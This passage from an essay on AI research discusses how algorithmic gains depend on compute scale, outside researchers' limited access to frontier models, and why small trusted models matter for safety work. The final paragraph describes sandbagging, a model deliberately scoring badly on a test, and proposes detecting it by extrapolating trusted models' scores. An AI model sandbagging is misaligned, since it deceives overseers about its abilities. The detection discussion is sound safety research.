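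Three of the largest advances in language models first appeared in papers whose final training runs used around 10^19 FLOP. They are the transformer, mixture-of-experts layers and multi-query attention, which saves memory by letting attention heads share some of what they store about earlier text. A run of that size takes three to fourteen hours on a machine with four A100s and is about ten million times smaller than a current frontier run. The first successful experiments were probably smaller still. But these three are famous because their effects were so large, and smaller improvements may be harder to detect in small models.

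*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support the opposite conclusion. It starts from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, they found that most had increased efficiency by less than a factor of two. Even with published estimates for the improvements they couldn't test, the total gain at small scale was less than a factor of 100.

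To explain the difference, they measured whether the gain from a new method depends on compute. Suppose the excess loss falls as C^(−a) for the old method and C^(−b) for the new one, where C is training compute. The new method then matches the old one with a fraction of the compute, and the saving grows as

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − a/b)

If the two exponents are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. With invented values of 0.08 for a and 0.10 for b, f grows as C^0.2, so a thousand times the compute makes the saving about four times as large.

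Switching to the transformer changed the exponent, but improvements made to the transformer since 2017 had almost no effect on it. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, the network most language models used before it. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount of compute for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3,360. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352. Replacing Kaplan's 2020 rule for dividing compute between parameters and data with Hoffmann's contributed another 3.7, and the rest came from improvements that help equally at every scale.

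They conclude that large developers have gained much more from new algorithms than small ones, and that small experiments can make an important method look less valuable than it is. The first conclusion follows if the extrapolation is right. The second needs qualifying, because their own models had at most 29 million parameters, and even at that scale the transformer won by a wide margin and its advantage was growing. Seeing that trend required a sweep over model sizes, since a researcher who tested both designs at only one size would have underestimated the transformer.

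The size of the later gain is much less certain than its direction. If the largest model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, its training took about 10^17 FLOP, so the extrapolation spans a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. The fit also subtracts the same irreducible loss, 1.9, from both designs. An assumption of this kind determined the result of Lourie and colleagues' comparison of pre-norm and post-norm. Few people have studied how to tune LSTMs at different sizes, so better settings might narrow the gap.

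A small-scale researcher needs the gain to be predictable, but it doesn't have to be constant across scales. For example, if 64 heads in multi-query attention share one set of stored values instead of keeping 64, the memory for those values shrinks 64-fold, and a researcher can calculate how much memory this will save in a large model. Methods that hurt small models but help large ones are more difficult, because a researcher who tests only at small scale will discard them. Changes that help at small scale can also hurt at larger scale, as Sholto Douglas, who was then training models at Google, said in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said researchers never know in advance whether a trend will hold.

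Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in model capabilities, and that compute is perhaps still the most important resource for AI research. Both can be true because a company needs a lot of compute to find better algorithms and check them at several sizes, even if its final training run is fairly modest. An outsider may have an equally good idea and still be unable to show that it works at scale.

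This problem is harder for safety researchers, because the benefit of a method for preventing deception usually doesn't show up in a smooth loss curve.

### Access as a separate limit

Even with thousands of GPUs, a university can't examine the activations of a model whose weights a company keeps private, or see how the company trained it. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI news site Transformer, that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on state-of-the-art models. Transformer also reports that access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

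*Model access for third-parties*, a post from mid-2026, argues that equal access for outside safety researchers should be one of the field's top priorities. It lists five ways a gap can open, in order of expected severity:

1. A company never releases its best model.
2. It releases the model months after its own staff start using it.
3. Safeguards on the public version block legitimate research.
4. The model costs too much, or the company limits how heavily outsiders can use it.
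5. Outsiders can't fine-tune the model for their own work.

The post is mainly about using AI to speed up research. It predicts that public models will lag three to six months behind internal ones. In one forecast it uses, the best model available in June 2028 speeds up software research 2.8-fold, and a model three months older speeds it up about twofold. By February 2029 the figures are 84-fold and ninefold, so the same delay would leave outsiders working at about a ninth of the speed of researchers with the best model. The post acknowledges that these numbers probably overstate the gap, since much outside research isn't software development. The forecast is also speculative, and the case for equal access is much weaker if AI progress doesn't accelerate.

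The post was wrong about safeguards, at least in the short term. It predicted that they wouldn't matter much, because no outside safety researcher seemed to be complaining about them. Several then complained in the replies. One wrote that cybersecurity safeguards had been a huge problem for research on AI control, including with Claude Opus 4.8. Another, who works on strategy, had been blocked fairly often in about five days of using Claude Fable. Companies can lift safeguards for people they trust, as OpenAI did when it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions.

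Another reply is that using a model to do research is different from studying the model. Researchers who use a model need the most capable version at a reasonable price, while those who study it need other things, such as the ability to fine-tune it, read its activations or write the beginning of its answer. This second kind of access matters more for the experiments in earlier sections. Even if a company made its best model available to everyone, outsiders might still be unable to repeat a fine-tuning or probing experiment on it.

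Even close access doesn't guarantee that outsiders can publish what they learn. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw a lot of internal evidence and could share their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and how they affected its findings, but readers still can't check the reasoning. According to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to go further by having evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. This will help a few specialised evaluators much more than the average university group.

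Company researchers face limits on publication too. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. Researchers who study open models can publish unwelcome results, and anyone with the same weights can check them, an advantage that the count of 521 works couldn't measure.

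### If research labour becomes cheap

*AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* argues that small models may become more attractive as AI systems take over more of the research. At present, researchers' time is often the main constraint, so it isn't always worth spending weeks on making an experiment smaller. When AI labour is plentiful, compute will be scarcer by comparison.

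The post gives an example that measures compute in forward passes, each a single run of a model to produce a prediction. Suppose an AI researcher uses 1,000 of its own passes to set up an experiment that takes a million passes of an equally large model. It could instead use 10,000 passes to find a way to run the experiment on a model that needs a hundredth of the compute. The experiment would then take the equivalent of 10,000 large-model passes, and the total would fall from 1,001,000 to 20,000. With the compute for the original experiment, the researcher could run about fifty small ones, including setup.

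The small version is therefore worthwhile even if it yields only a few percent as much useful information, provided that the information from many such experiments adds up. Sometimes it won't, since fifty experiments on a weak model may all fail to show whether a method still works on a more capable one. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly argues that AI agents do well on tasks with a score anyone can check, but that it is hard to build such a task for whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

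Small models will also become more capable, which should reduce floor effects. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to match a given capability has been falling 16- to 60-fold a year. At those rates, a capability that now takes 10^26 FLOP could be reached with a week's training on four A100s in roughly three to five years. At the older estimate of threefold a year, it would take about twelve years. The faster rates depend heavily on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Gundlach and colleagues' results also suggest that efficiency improves more slowly at small scale. Frontier models will keep improving too, so an academic who can train a model as good as today's best in 2030 may still be as far behind the frontier as academics are now.

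Another reason to keep working on weaker models is that they may be easier to trust. To test a method for detecting misalignment, researchers need a normal model for comparison, and the test fails if that model is secretly misaligned too. *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* raises the possibility that the strongest models people can confidently trust will be no more capable than today's. In that case, some experiments would still need such models, no matter how much compute researchers had.

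Trusted small models could also help detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. A researcher would measure an ability across several sizes of trusted model, then extend the trend to predict the score of a larger, untrusted one. If the trend predicts 70% and the larger model scores 50%, the model may be sandbagging, or the trend may not hold at that size. The researcher could then fine-tune the larger model on correct answers to see whether the missing ability appears, but outsiders often don't have the access this requires.
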